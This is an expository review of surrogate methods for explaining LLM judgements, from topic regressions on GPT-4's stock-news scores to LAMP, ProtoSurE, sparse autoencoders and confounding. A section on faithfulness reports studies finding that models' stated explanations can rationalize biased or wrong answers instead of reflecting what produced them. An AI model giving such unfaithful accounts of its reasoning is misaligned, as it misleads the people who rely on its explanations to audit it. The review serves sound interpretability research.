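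The matching coefficients also add little once the groups match. Both regressions use the same scores, so a topic's average depends only on which headlines are in it. If two topics of equal size share 95 per cent of their headlines, their average scores can differ by at most 0.1, whatever reasons GPT-4 gave. But topics of similar size may still contain different headlines, and the adjusted Rand index would show how much they overlap.

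The sizes match more closely than one would expect from the explanations alone. Three explanation topics, with 741, 122 and 108 members, have exactly the same representative sentence: "This indicates insider confidence in the company's future performance." They appear to correspond to two headline topics about directors' share trades, one of them at banks, and a third about insider trades at bank holding companies. These topics contain 751, 111 and 125 headlines. The sentence doesn't mention directors or banks, so it is hard to see how a topic model could recover the three groups from it. Perhaps GPT-4 worded its other explanations differently for each group. The topic model's input may also have still contained some of the headline text, although the appendix describes no such step. In that case, part of the agreement would come from that shared text.

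Using explanation topics instead of headline topics slightly lowers the R-squared for predicting both models' scores, by 0.1 points for GPT-4 and 0.2 for GPT-3.5. The explanations appear to be GPT-4's, since Lopez-Lira and Tang discuss them as such. If they revealed something about GPT-4's judgement that the headlines did not, explanation topics should predict GPT-4's scores better than headline topics do, with a smaller advantage for GPT-3.5's. With 60 topics, there is no sign that the explanations contain extra information about GPT-4's scores.

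### Where the labels differ

Comparing the two lists is still useful for checking what a topic contains. The headline topic "Executive Stock Transactions" appears to be about purchases, so its negative coefficient looks odd. An explanation topic of almost the same size has the keywords "lack confidence company" and a representative sentence about an executive selling shares. If the two topics cover the same trades, many of them are probably sales, which would help explain GPT-4's low scores.

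The largest explanation topic has 10,514 members and is labeled "Conference Visibility for Investors". Its representative sentence is about a healthcare conference. The largest headline topic, "Therapeutics Offerings and Clinical Trials", is almost the same size. Both labels may describe only one part of a broad group of healthcare news.

The hotel topic also has a likely counterpart, "Strong Performance Boosts Stocks", which has 245 explanations, similar coefficients and a representative sentence about rising profits at MGM Resorts, a hotel and casino company. This suggests that the hotel topic includes news about several companies in the industry, not only share purchases at Hilton Grand Vacations. The explanation label is less informative here because strong performance could occur in any industry.

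### How an explanation can reveal the score

Even without YES and NO, an explanation can reveal the answer. GPT-4 often ended its sentence by saying that the news was likely to boost the stock price or could hurt it. A reader can guess the score from that ending, and the topics can also predict it if the embeddings place the two kinds of sentence far enough apart.

Suppose GPT-4 scores 200 headlines about company results, half +1 and half −1. A single headline topic covering all of them would explain none of the variance in the scores. But suppose the topic model splits GPT-4's explanations into two topics of 100, one mostly about boosts to the stock price and the other mostly about damage to it. If 90 explanations in the first topic accompany positive scores and 90 in the second accompany negative ones, the topic averages are 0.8 and −0.8, and R-squared is 0.64. The analyst would have learned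 only that GPT-4's explanations usually agree with its scores.

The explanation topics don't seem to have separated good news from bad on a large scale in the stock-news study. If they had, their R-squared should have been well above that of the headline topics. One topic of 730 explanations has both "stock price negatively" and "stock price positively" as keywords. The clusters seem to follow the subject of the news more than the verdict. Other embeddings or smaller clusters might still separate the verdicts, so the risk remains for anyone who uses the method elsewhere.

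An analyst can test for the problem by deleting phrases such as "boost the stock price" and fitting the topics again. If R-squared drops sharply, the earlier fit relied on the verdict. But some phrases contain both a verdict and a reason. Deleting "could lose its acquisition premium", for example, would remove what made the Humana explanation informative.

### Answer first, reason after

An LLM writes from left to right, and each new word can depend on everything before it. With the standard stock-news prompt, GPT-4 wrote YES or NO before its one-sentence explanation, so the answer could influence the explanation but not the reverse. The explanation might still describe what led to the answer, or it might be a plausible defence made up afterwards.

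Lopez-Lira and Tang ran 1,000 randomly chosen headlines through GPT-4 again, this time asking for the reasoning first, to check whether the order mattered. These are the numbers of headlines with each pair of answers.

| Answer first | Reason first: NO | Reason first: UNKNOWN | Reason first: YES |
|---|---|---|---|
| NO | 168 | 2 | 0 |
| UNKNOWN | 10 | 347 | 9 |
| YES | 6 | 38 | 420 |

The answers match for 935 headlines, which gives a kappa of 0.90. Only six answers reversed completely, all from YES to NO. GPT-4 was slightly less positive when it reasoned first, with an average score of 0.245 instead of 0.294. Some of the 65 changes may be ordinary variation between runs, since the check doesn't include a second run of the original prompt.

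The scores therefore hardly depend on whether GPT-4 reasons first, which favours a surrogate built on headline topics. The effect on the explanation topics is less clear. The topic analysis excludes neutral scores, and 40 of the 634 headlines with a YES or NO under the standard prompt became UNKNOWN when GPT-4 reasoned first. About 6 per cent of those headlines would have dropped out of the analysis, and a smaller number of others would have entered it.

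More importantly, the check compares only the answers, not the reasons. GPT-4's answers would match if the same considerations decided them under both prompts, but they would also match if the headline largely determined the answer from the start and GPT-4 then produced reasoning that led to it. Asking for the reason first means the reason could affect the answer, but doesn't show that it did.

### Whether stated reasons reflect what changed the answer

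An explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. Chen and colleagues point to several earlier findings that cast doubt on whether models' explanations are faithful. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) found that a model's step-by-step explanations can rationalize biased or wrong answers. *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (Webson and Pavlick, 2022) found that models often performed just as well with irrelevant or misleading instructions. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) found that accuracy barely fell when random labels replaced the correct ones in a prompt's worked examples.

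Unfaithful explanations would be a particular problem for topic surrogates because the same omission can recur across a whole dataset. Suppose an LLM gives lower scores to news about small companies but always attributes its low scores to the event in the headline. The explanation topics would cover lawsuits, offerings and weak results, but not company size. Collecting more explanations would not help, because they would all omit company size.

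#### LAMP

LAMP, the local surrogate method by Chen and colleagues, tests whether an LLM's reported probability changes predictably with the weights of its stated factors, which is a narrower property than faithfulness. The steps for a film review are as follows.

1. Ask the LLM ten times how likely the review is to be positive, and each time have it list five factors with importance weights.
2. Have the LLM merge the resulting 50 factors into five themes and give each theme a weight.
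3. Change the five weights slightly at random and ask for the probability again, given the same review and the new weights. Repeat this 50 times.
4. Fit a linear regression of the probabilities on the weights.

The size of the changes matters. If they are too large, a straight line may no longer describe how the probability responds, and if they are too small, the LLM's random variation hides the response. Chen and colleagues approximate the surrogate's mean squared error for changes of up to $\delta$ as

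$$\text{MSE}(\delta) = \frac{1}{36}\lVert H\rVert_F^2\,\delta^4 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n\delta^d},$$

where $\lVert H\rVert_F$ measures the curvature, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, $n$ is the number of repetitions and $d$ is the number of factors. The first term grows with $\delta$ and the second shrinks. They estimate the value that minimizes the total and discard any repetitions with larger changes, which raised R-squared by between 0.01 and 0.16.

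LAMP was tested on film reviews, prompts that an LLM had to classify as harmless or controversial, and texts that might be hateful. These are the average R-squared values.

| LLM | Film reviews | Controversial prompts | Hateful texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Mistral Large | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

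The lowest R-squared values are weak evidence of any response, because with 50 repetitions and five factors, weights that had no effect would still produce an R-squared of about 0.10 on average. Adjusting for this reduces 0.16 to about 0.06 and 0.42 to about 0.35.

R-squared can be low even when a straight line is the right shape. When an LLM is almost certain of its answer, its probability hardly moves, so there is little variation to explain. For GPT-4.1-mini on film reviews, R-squared was 0.59 when the probability was between 0.2 and 0.8, but 0.39 when it was closer to 0 or 1.

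Another difficulty with telling the LLM which weights to use is that the surrogate might work only with these artificial changes, as Chen and colleagues note in their conference slides. An LLM may follow an instruction to treat the acting as more important even if acting played no part in its original answer. The researchers therefore had an LLM rewrite the texts to reflect the changed weights, then asked for a new probability and new weights. The surrogate used the new weights to predict the new probability, with an average squared error between 0.004 and 0.076 across the twelve combinations of LLM and dataset. Always guessing 0.5 gave errors between 0.12 and 0.23 in eleven of the twelve. The remaining figure, 0.36, must be a mistake, because the squared error of that guess can't exceed 0.25.

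Chen and colleagues conclude that the stated factors actually control the answer. Their result shows at least that the LLMs' weights and probabilities tend to change together. But the LLM generated both from the rewritten text, so both could result from an overall assessment that the review had become more favourable. The test doesn't rule out that this assessment depended on something the LLM never listed.

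People's agreement with the factors can't show whether those factors affected the LLM's answers either. On 13 medical cases, three gastroenterologists judged whether each factor pushed the diagnosis in the expected direction. Their agreement with LAMP ranged from 0.46 for Mistral Large to 0.70 for GPT-4.1-mini, compared with 0.635 with each other. A doctor can confirm that a symptom *should* count towards a diagnosis without knowing whether the LLM used it.

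#### One text or the whole dataset

LAMP's R-squared values are not comparable with the 34.5 per cent for explanation topics, because LAMP measures variation among repeated answers about one text, while the topic regression measures variation between tens of thousands of headlines. Suppose an LLM is almost certain that every reverse stock split is bad news. Changing the weights for one such headline would barely move the probability, so the local R-squared could be close to zero. Across the dataset, reverse splits would still have a large negative coefficient, because the LLM scores them much lower than other news.

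An analyst also cannot simply average LAMP's coefficients to get a global explanation, because the five factors differ from text to text. One headline's factors might include dilution and debt, and another's a new chief executive. To combine them, the analyst would have to give the LLM one fixed list of factors for all headlines, which would miss any reason not on the list. It would also be expensive, because 50 repetitions for each of the 87,699 stock-news headlines would take about 4.4 million queries.

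## Surrogates built on other features

An LLM should give the invented headlines "Alder Foods raises profit forecast after strong sales" and "Alder Foods cuts profit forecast after weak sales" scores of +1 and −1. A topic model would probably put both in the same topic, as BERTopic seems to have done with rises and falls in share prices, and the surrogate would have to predict the same score for both.

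Topics can miss other differences in the same way. The same dividend topic may cover a company that will cut its dividend and one that will not, or a rise of 1 per cent and a rise of 60 per cent. Two articles about a merger can take opposite sides or differ in tone. An LLM may also simply favour longer documents. An analyst can measure some of these differences directly, as Hemenway and Wolfe did with sentence length and punctuation in essays, but such counts don't show whether a forecast went up or down. Researchers have tried several other kinds of feature, though not always to explain LLM scores.

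### Words and sentences inside a text

An early method kept the topics but applied them to words instead of documents. Havaldar, Stein and colleagues (2023), in *TopEx*, wanted to compare language models and found that explanations based on tens of thousands of separate words were too long to read. They began with Shapley values, which divide a model's output for one text among its words. They averaged the size of each word's values over the dataset to get its importance $g_w$, then added up the words in each topic:

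$$G_t = \sum_w P(\text{topic } t \mid w)\, g_w.$$

The weight $P(\text{topic } t \mid w)$ measures how strongly a word $w$ belongs to topic $t$. It comes from LDA or a ready-made dictionary of word categories.

Havaldar and colleagues trained two small language models, DistilRoBERTa and GPT-2, to predict the star ratings of Yelp reviews. They measured how important each of 30 LDA topics was to each model, scaling the importances to sum to 1. A topic about dining was 0.012 more important to DistilRoBERTa than to GPT-2, and one about negativity was 0.012 more important to GPT-2. These gaps are noticeable because each topic would score about 0.033 if all 30 mattered equally. Comparing the models' accuracy on five-star reviews would not have revealed these differences, since the accuracies were similar (78 and 76 per cent). Havaldar and colleagues don't report whether the gaps persist when the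 models are retrained.

TopEx can show that a model responds to both the food and the service in one review, whereas a topic indicator would assign the whole review to one subject. But it ignores the sign of the Shapley values, so it can't show whether a topic raises or lowers the rating. For example, "raises" and "cuts" could both be important in the Alder Foods headlines and add to the same topic. Havaldar and colleagues also excluded the 100 most frequent words, probably including "not", from the LDA topics. TopEx makes no predictions of its own, so it has no fidelity to measure.

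ProtoSurE, a method from Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2026), in *Making Sense of LLM Decisions*, does predict the label an LLM gives a text. Its features are the similarities between the text's sentences and a set of prototypes, which are points in the embedding space. The prototypes start at the centres of k-means clusters of sentences, and training then moves them to positions that better reproduce the LLM's labels. A reader sees each prototype as the nearest real sentence. Leaving out the constant, the score for label $c$ is

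$$\text{score}_c = \sum_i \sum_k w_{ck} \cos(h_i, p_k),$$

where $h_i$ is the embedding of sentence $i$, $p_k$ is prototype $k$ and $w_{ck}$ is a learned weight.

In Wei and colleagues' example, a sentence in a hotel review describes the room as spotless and has a similarity of 0.92 to a prototype about cleanliness. That prototype's weight for "positive" is 0.95, so the sentence adds 0.87 to the positive score. Sentences about the staff and the breakfast add 0.70 and 0.45. The total of 2.02 exceeds the negative score of 0.45, so the surrogate predicts a positive label.

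Wei and colleagues tested ProtoSurE on four open LLMs with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using film reviews, hotel reviews, encyclopaedia entries and consumer complaints. They report that it agreed with the LLMs on 89.6 per cent of texts on average. For Llama 3.1 8B, agreement ranged from 83.2 per cent on complaints to 98.4 per cent on hotel reviews. With that model, 128 training examples were enough to reach 96.5 per cent on hotel reviews. The methods they compared it with only rank parts of a text by importance, so the results don't show whether an ordinary logistic regression on embeddings would agree with the LLMs as often.

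They also removed the sentences that ProtoSurE ranked as most important and measured how far the LLM's confidence in its label fell. The average fall was 0.19 for three of the open LLMs, compared with 0.14 for the best rival method. On hotel reviews with GPT-4o-mini, ProtoSurE's fall was only 0.005. This was still the largest fall of any method, but one so small is weak evidence that ProtoSurE had found what the LLM relied on.

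ProtoSurE could separate the Alder Foods headlines because it trains on the LLM's labels, so one prototype could end up near headlines about raised forecasts and another near headlines about cuts. But a headline usually has only one sentence, so the method couldn't benefit from weighing several sentences against each other. Explanations also generally became more faithful with more prototypes, and Wei and colleagues tried up to 4,000, which is too many for a person to read.

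### Topics behind the next word

A surrogate can also reproduce what an LLM is about to write. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Bayesian Inference to Uncover the Latent Themes of Large Language Models*, trained a neural topic model on the next-word probabilities of Llama 3.2 1B. At each point in a text, an encoder network takes the LLM's hidden state, the numbers it has computed from the words so far, and turns it into a mixture of topics $\theta$. A decoder then tries to reproduce the LLM's probabilities from the mixture alone. Training minimizes

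$$-\sum_w p_{\text{LLM}}(w \mid \text{context}) \log p(w \mid \theta) + \lambda D_{\text{KL}},$$

averaged over mixtures drawn from the encoder. The first term is small when the topics give high probability to the words the LLM favours. The second, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how far the encoder's distribution over mixtures strays from a standard one, and $\lambda$ sets how much that matters. Zhang and colleagues argued that LLMs implicitly infer topics and then predict words from them. Here a separate model carries out those two steps explicitly.

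The topics were easy to read. On news articles, with 50 topics, GPT-4o rated the coherence of their top words at 2.74 on a scale from 1 to 3, compared with 2.44 for the best of five existing topic models. On encyclopaedia entries, the lead was only 2.78 to 2.76. The topic mixtures were also useful for choosing worked examples for the LLM's prompt. The LLM classified encyclopaedia entries with 74 per cent accuracy when given examples with similar topic mixtures, 66 per cent when given examples with similar next-word probabilities and 53 per cent when given no examples.

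Neither result measures how closely the topics reproduce the LLM's probabilities (fidelity), and the main text gives no figure for it. The decoder covers only the 2,000 most frequent words in each dataset, so even a perfect fit would leave out much of what the LLM could write.

The method can detect a change of subject from one word to the next, which a single indicator for a whole document can't do. But it would probably not separate the Alder Foods headlines, because its topics group interchangeable words, such as "crime", "drama", "thriller" and "romance", and "raises" and "cuts" are interchangeable in most headlines. The method also needs the LLM's hidden states, which rules out most commercial models.

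### Simulated patients

An analyst who writes the inputs can choose the features in advance. In *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) invented 20,000 patients by independently drawing values for 20 risk factors for heart disease and stroke, such as age, smoking and blood pressure. They described each patient in words and asked GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro ten times each for the patient's ten-year risk. They then regressed the answers on the risk factors.

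The three regressions had R-squared values between 0.68 and 0.88. With the other factors held constant, diabetes added 14.6 percentage points to GPT-4's risk estimate, 8.3 to Claude's and 4.9 to Gemini's.

Because the factors vary independently, these differences don't arise from diabetic patients also being older or heavier. In headlines, by contrast, features can be correlated. Reverse stock splits, for example, occur mostly at struggling companies. But drawing the factors independently also produces some patients who could not exist. Han and colleagues drew diabetes separately from HbA1c, the blood-sugar measure that doctors use to diagnose it, so a patient "without diabetes" could have a clearly diabetic reading. The coefficient on diabetes therefore partly describes how the LLMs handle contradictions.

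Their experiment on kidney function shows the benefit more clearly. Doctors once used a formula that raised estimates of Black patients' kidney function by about 16 per cent, an adjustment that medical bodies have since rejected. Han and colleagues varied only age, sex, race and creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. They regressed the logarithm of each LLM's estimate on these features, so that the effect of race became a multiplier. The multiplier was 1.153 for GPT-4, 1.227 for Claude and 1.008 for Gemini. For otherwise identical patients, Claude's estimate was about 23 per cent higher if the patient was Black, which could hide kidney disease. A topic regression on real medical notes could not easily have separated the effect of race from the effects of differences in patients' health.

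The confidence intervals for heart disease and stroke are probably too narrow. Their widths are consistent with a regression that treats all 200,000 answers from an LLM as independent. But Han and colleagues set the temperature to 0, so the ten answers about each patient will often be identical. If they were always identical, the intervals should be about three times as wide, and GPT-4's coefficient on waist-to-hip ratio (0.43, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.71) would no longer differ significantly from zero.

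Han and colleagues also cite the surrogate's accuracy in its defence. Among 357,113 people in the UK Biobank, a large health study, the surrogate for GPT-4 ranked people by risk slightly better than two standard clinical formulas did. That might make it a useful medical tool, but it is little evidence of how well the surrogate matches GPT-4. They also see an advantage in the surrogate's predictions varying smoothly, while the LLMs' answers cluster around certain values. But if the goal is to explain the LLMs, the surrogate's failure to reproduce this clustering is a flaw.

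### Features written as statements

An LLM can turn headlines into something similar to lists of risk factors. *Explaining Datasets in Words* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses statements such as "discusses the U.S. Election" as features. An LLM checks each statement against each text and records 1 if it is true and 0 if it isn't. These features look like topic indicators, but several can be true of the same text, and a statement can describe anything a reader could judge. For example, "reports a higher profit forecast" would separate the Alder Foods headlines.

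To explain how groups of texts differ, the method fits a logistic regression and searches for statements that improve it, so the analyst doesn't have to think of them.

1. Represent each unknown statement as a direction in the embedding space, and adjust the directions and the regression weights until they predict the groups well.
2. Sort some texts by how far they point in one of the directions, show them to an LLM and ask what the texts at the high end have in common.
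3. Check the LLM's suggestions against the texts and keep those whose answers of 0 and 1 best match the direction.
4. Find the statement that contributes least to the fit, search for a better one and repeat.

Zhong and colleagues tested whether the same search could recover known categories when used for clustering. On 2,048 encyclopaedia entries, it found "schools" for the category "school", with an F1 score of 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. But a single statement about species of plant or animal was the best match for both "animal" (0.65) and "plant" (0.68), and "music" was the best match for "artist" (0.37). An easily read statement can therefore still cover the wrong set of texts.

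The categories in these tests were not LLM outputs, but Zhong and colleagues also used their framework to find types of task on which one language model outperforms another. This is close to a regression that predicts the difference in performance between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 from topics. Unlike the factors Chen and colleagues used in LAMP, the statements are the same for every text, so their coefficients describe the whole dataset.

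The label on a BERTopic cluster can be wrong without affecting the coefficients. Statements avoid this weakness because their wording determines which texts count, although the LLM that checks the texts can still make mistakes. Checking 60 statements against 87,699 headlines would also take about 5.3 million judgements. The search uses the scores to choose the statements, so an analyst needs new headlines to test the coefficients, even after a single run.

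### Features from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder produces a large set of candidate features without using the scores. It is a neural network that learns to rebuild each embedding from a few active features in a long list:

$$e_i \approx \sum_m z_{im} d_m,$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding of text $i$, $d_m$ is the direction of feature $m$ and most of the activations $z_{im}$ are zero. The restriction tends to produce features with one recognizable meaning each, so a text about a cut in a profit forecast might activate one feature for forecasts and another for cuts.

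HypotheSAEs, a method by Movva and colleagues (2025), uses such features to explain any variable attached to a set of texts. *Position* (2025), which recommends sparse autoencoders for discovering unknown patterns, summarizes the procedure. The analyst trains the autoencoder on the embeddings, selects the features that best predict the variable, usually with a lasso, and has an LLM describe each one. The descriptions are hypotheses, for example that headlines with a certain property attract more readers. An LLM can then check each description directly against new texts, as it does with the statements of Zhong and colleagues.

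Sparse autoencoders have helped to describe LLMs' writing more often than their judgements. Movva and colleagues used features of LLM responses to predict which response people preferred, and found that people often preferred toxic ones. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares the responses of different LLMs. Polite offers of further help were 46.3 points more common in Grok-4's responses than in GPT-5's, a stylistic difference that topics would miss. Neither study fitted a surrogate to scores that an LLM gave.

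#### Holding the topic fixed

The features that best predict a score may only reflect a background difference. Xu, Liu and Ai (2026), in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, give the example of American politicians who mention national parks. The mentions help predict a politician's party, but only because some states have much more public land than others. They therefore change how HypotheSAEs selects features so that the researcher can name background variables (covariates) to hold fixed.

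Their main method subtracts group averages. If text $i$ belongs to group $g$, the lasso uses

$$\tilde{z}_{im} = z_{im} - \bar{z}_m^{(g)}, \qquad \tilde{y}_i = y_i - \bar{y}^{(g)},$$

where $y_i$ is the variable to explain and the bars mark averages within the group. It also gives texts in small groups more weight, so that large groups don't dominate the choice.

For LLM scores, the groups could be topics. Subtracting each topic's average would leave only the variation that the topics don't explain. The lasso would then select features that separate high scores from low ones within a topic, such as whether a forecast went up or down. An analyst could keep the readable topic coefficients and add a few features for what the topics miss.

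This works only if a feature pushes the score in the same direction in every group. The feature "reports an increase" should raise the score of a headline about profits but lower the score of one about debts, and the two effects could cancel. For such cases, Xu and colleagues offer a second method, which multiplies each feature by the covariates so that its effect can differ between groups.

They tested both methods on summaries of congressional bills, arranged so that they knew which differences the methods should find. When the relevant topics were rare, subtracting averages with the extra weighting reached an F1 score of 0.53, compared with 0.23 for the ordinary lasso, and the second method did no better than the lasso. When the differences reversed between two periods, the second method scored 0.58 and the lasso 0.36, and subtracting averages did not significantly improve the score. An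 analyst therefore has to judge beforehand whether reversals are likely.

On real texts, Xu and colleagues used speeches to explain the party affiliation of members of Congress, and classroom transcripts to explain the quality of mathematics teaching. They have not applied the method to LLM scores. Experts rated hypotheses for helpfulness, giving 3.10 out of 5 to those that only the new method found and 2.50 to those that only the ordinary lasso found. The comparison used five hypotheses from each method, with two raters for each dataset.

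### How the features compare

To test whether an LLM responds to a feature, an analyst would ideally change only that feature. This is simple only with the simulated patients. It is impossible with topic indicators, because moving a headline into one topic takes it out of another. With statements or autoencoder features, the analyst can rewrite a text, but changing "cuts" to "raises" may also change its tone and several related features. The fidelity figures below come from different datasets and measures, so readers can't tell from them which features work best.

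| Features | What they have explained | Readability | Fidelity reported | Cost | Independent changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic indicators | GPT scores of headlines | High, if the labels are right | R-squared of 0.35 for GPT-4 | Low once the scores exist | No |
| Word importance by topic (TopEx) | Labels from small fine-tuned language models | High, but without direction | None | Many runs of the model per text | Only by editing words |
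| Prototype sentences (ProtoSurE) | Labels from prompted LLMs | Good with few prototypes | 89.6% average agreement | As few as 128 labelled texts, plus training | Partly, by adding or removing sentences |
| Topics behind the next word | Next-word probabilities of one LLM | High | None in the main text | Access to hidden states, plus training | No |
| Simulated risk factors | Medical estimates by three LLMs | High | R-squared of 0.68–0.88 for heart disease and stroke | 20,000 to 200,000 answers per LLM | Yes |
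| Statements checked by an LLM | Mostly other labels, but also differences between LLMs | High | Recovery of known categories, not LLM scores | One check per text and statement | Sometimes, by rewriting |
| Sparse autoencoder features | Reader engagement, human preferences, party and teaching quality | Depends on the LLM's descriptions | None for LLM scores | Training an autoencoder, with few LLM calls | Sometimes, by rewriting |

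## Whether a well-fitting surrogate explains the model

Lopez-Lira and Tang's coefficient of 0.498 on share repurchases means that, in their sample, GPT-4 scored headlines in the repurchase cluster about half a point higher, on average, than unclassified headlines with the same similarity to their explanations. It does not show that GPT-4 gave the higher scores because the headlines were about repurchases, that it has some internal notion of a repurchase, or that it would treat next year's repurchases the same way. Readers may draw these conclusions from the coefficient, but a regression can fit very well without any of them being true.

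### When a topic coincides with a name

Suppose an LLM scores 100 headlines +1 or −1. Forty report vehicle recalls, all by an invented carmaker called Norvik. The other 60 are unclassified and do not mention Norvik. The LLM gives −1 to 36 of the recall headlines and +1 to 42 of the others, so the mean score is −0.8 for recalls and 0.4 for the others. The coefficient on recalls is −1.2, and R-squared is 0.35.

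The LLM may be giving lower scores to headlines about recalls, or it may have learned in training to give lower scores to any headline that names Norvik. An indicator for Norvik would be the same column of 0s and 1s as the indicator for recalls, so the coefficient, standard error and R-squared would be the same with either. The two explanations differ only in what they imply for headlines outside the dataset.

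| New headline | Expected score if the LLM marks down recalls | Expected score if it marks down Norvik |
|---|---|---|
| Norvik recalls cars | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| A rival recalls cars | −0.8 | 0.4 |
| Norvik opens a factory | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| A rival opens a factory | 0.4 | 0.4 |

More headlines of the same kind would not help, and neither would sample splitting, because the topic and the name would coincide in both halves.

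In real data the overlap is usually partial. If the two effects simply add up, the coefficient in a regression on the topic alone is

$$b = \tau + \gamma\,(p_1 - p_0),$$

where $\tau$ is the effect of the topic, $\gamma$ is the effect of the name, and $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the shares of headlines that name the company in the topic and in the reference group. Suppose 36 of the 40 recall headlines and 4 of the 60 others name Norvik, and the LLM responds only to the name, with $\gamma = -1.2$. The coefficient on recalls is then −1.2 × (0.90 − 0.07), or −1.0, although recalls have no effect at all.

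Adding an indicator for Norvik would bring the recall coefficient back to about zero. But this correction relies on the eight headlines in which the topic or the name appears without the other, and the analyst has to suspect that the name matters before adding the indicator. Analysts using BERTopic have good reason to suspect names, since BERTopic may have built the "hotel" and "fitness equipment" topics around Hilton and Peloton. The same formula applies to anything that tends to accompany a topic, such as small companies, gloomy wording or long headlines.

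### Whether the model represents the topic

A topic coefficient can't show that an LLM represents the topic, because the LLM may respond only to words that are typical of it.

Looking inside a model does not automatically settle whether a surrogate explains it, because an internal pattern can be easy to find and very consistent without revealing what changes the output. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compared attention, the weights a network gives to different parts of its input, across five open LLMs. For a typical pair of models, one model's attention to the sentences of a prompt accounted for 90 per cent of the variance in the other's. But attention accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variance in how deleting a sentence shifted another model's answer, and about 20 per cent of the variance in the size of that shift, ignoring its direction.

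### Different features, same fit

Two surrogates can fit equally well but explain the same scores differently. For example, a dataset might have 100 headlines about lawsuits, 90 gloomy and 10 upbeat, and 100 about buybacks, 10 gloomy and 90 upbeat. The LLM scores every gloomy lawsuit headline −1 and every upbeat buyback headline +1. In the other 20 headlines, topic and tone conflict, and its score follows the topic half the time and the tone the other half. A surrogate that uses only topic and one that uses only tone would each match 190 of the 200 scores.

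A regression on topic alone puts buybacks 1.8 points above lawsuits, and a regression on tone alone puts upbeat headlines 1.8 points above gloomy ones. Each has an R-squared of 0.81. When the regression includes both features, each coefficient is 1.0 and R-squared is 0.90. An analyst who had measured only topic could not tell that nearly half of the 1.8 points was due to tone.

A surrogate can have perfect fidelity while using the wrong feature. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) prove this in *How do I fool you?* with an example in which two inputs are always equal. The model's output depends on whether the second input is at least zero, and the surrogate's depends on whether the first is, so their outputs always match.

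They then produced the effect with real data on about 32,000 defendants released on bail in the United States. They built a classifier that used race and gender, among other features, to predict whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime. They fitted three surrogates to its predictions, each a short set of if-then rules. Only one could use race and gender. On held-out defendants, that one agreed with the classifier 98.9 per cent of the time, and the others 97.3 and 98.2 per cent. The surrogates without race and gender did almost as well because other features carried much of the same information.

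Adding more features doesn't necessarily produce a single explanation. Many of the 61 writing features that Hemenway and Wolfe used were correlated, and some were combinations of others. They warn that such combinations redistribute information already in their parts, so feature importances don't give a unique causal breakdown of the scores. Their surrogates for Expression and for Conventions shared 15 to 18 of their 20 most important features, although the two traits are supposed to measure different things. The models may respond to the same qualities for both traits, or the shared features may stand in for different qualities that tend to occur in the same essays.

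### The same model on another corpus

A topic coefficient can change when the LLM has not, because the topic contains several kinds of document. If a share $\pi_j$ of the topic's documents are of kind $j$, and the LLM gives that kind an average score of $m_j$, then

$$b = \sum_j \pi_j m_j - \bar{s}_0,$$

where $\bar{s}_0$ is the mean score of the reference group. The largest stock-news topic, for instance, seems to combine successful drug trials with share offerings. Suppose an LLM scores trials 0.8 and offerings −0.4 on average, and the unclassified headlines average 0.2. In a year when 70 per cent of the topic is trials, its mean score is 0.44 and the coefficient is +0.24. In a year when only 30 per cent is trials, the mean is −0.04 and the coefficient is −0.24.

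Someone comparing the two years would wrongly conclude that the LLM's outputs had become less favorable to healthcare news. An analyst can guard against this by reading a sample from each year, estimating the mix of document types and recalculating the coefficient as if that mix had stayed the same. This works only for types the analyst has noticed, and the mix in the reference group can shift too.

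The fit can also deteriorate. The fidelity of Eshbaugh's linear surrogate for house prices fell from about 0.65 to 0.29 in the poorest tenth of the income distribution, because a straight line described the network much less accurately there. These were small networks with numerical inputs, but an LLM's behaviour is no more likely to stay linear outside the data used for fitting. Hemenway and Wolfe don't claim that their surrogates would fit other writing prompts or age groups, even though the results were similar across the six models they studied.

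### Agreeing on the answer but not on what drives it

*Surrogate Fidelity* measures how far models that agree in their outputs also agree in what those outputs respond to. Its surrogates are open LLMs that stand in for closed ones, rather than topic regressions, and they are not fitted to the closed models' answers. Researchers who can't see inside a closed LLM often study open ones instead and hope that the findings carry over.

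Chlenski and colleagues compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, mainly on BoolQ, a set of true-or-false questions about short passages. For each of 3,270 prompts they recorded the log-odds of the answer,

$$\ell(x) = \log P(\text{true} \mid x) - \log P(\text{false} \mid x).$$

The squared correlation between two models' log-odds, which they call prediction fidelity, shows how well the models agree on answers and confidence. They then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded the change,

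$$\Delta\ell_i = \ell(x) - \ell(x \text{ without sentence } i).$$

Attribution fidelity is the squared correlation between the changes in two models' outputs when sentences are deleted. It is high when each deletion moves both outputs in the same direction by proportionate amounts.

Over all 55 pairs of models, the median prediction fidelity was 0.718 and the median attribution fidelity was 0.451. Deleting single words instead of sentences lowered attribution fidelity to 0.168. Random variation explains little of the gap between prediction and attribution fidelity, because rerunning every model five times showed that noise alone would still have allowed an attribution fidelity of at least 0.913 for any pair. Across BoolQ and three other benchmarks, prediction fidelity exceeded attribution fidelity in 360 of 385 comparisons.

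The size of the gap depends on which questions go into the comparison, as these BoolQ medians show.

| Questions included | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", and both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", and both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

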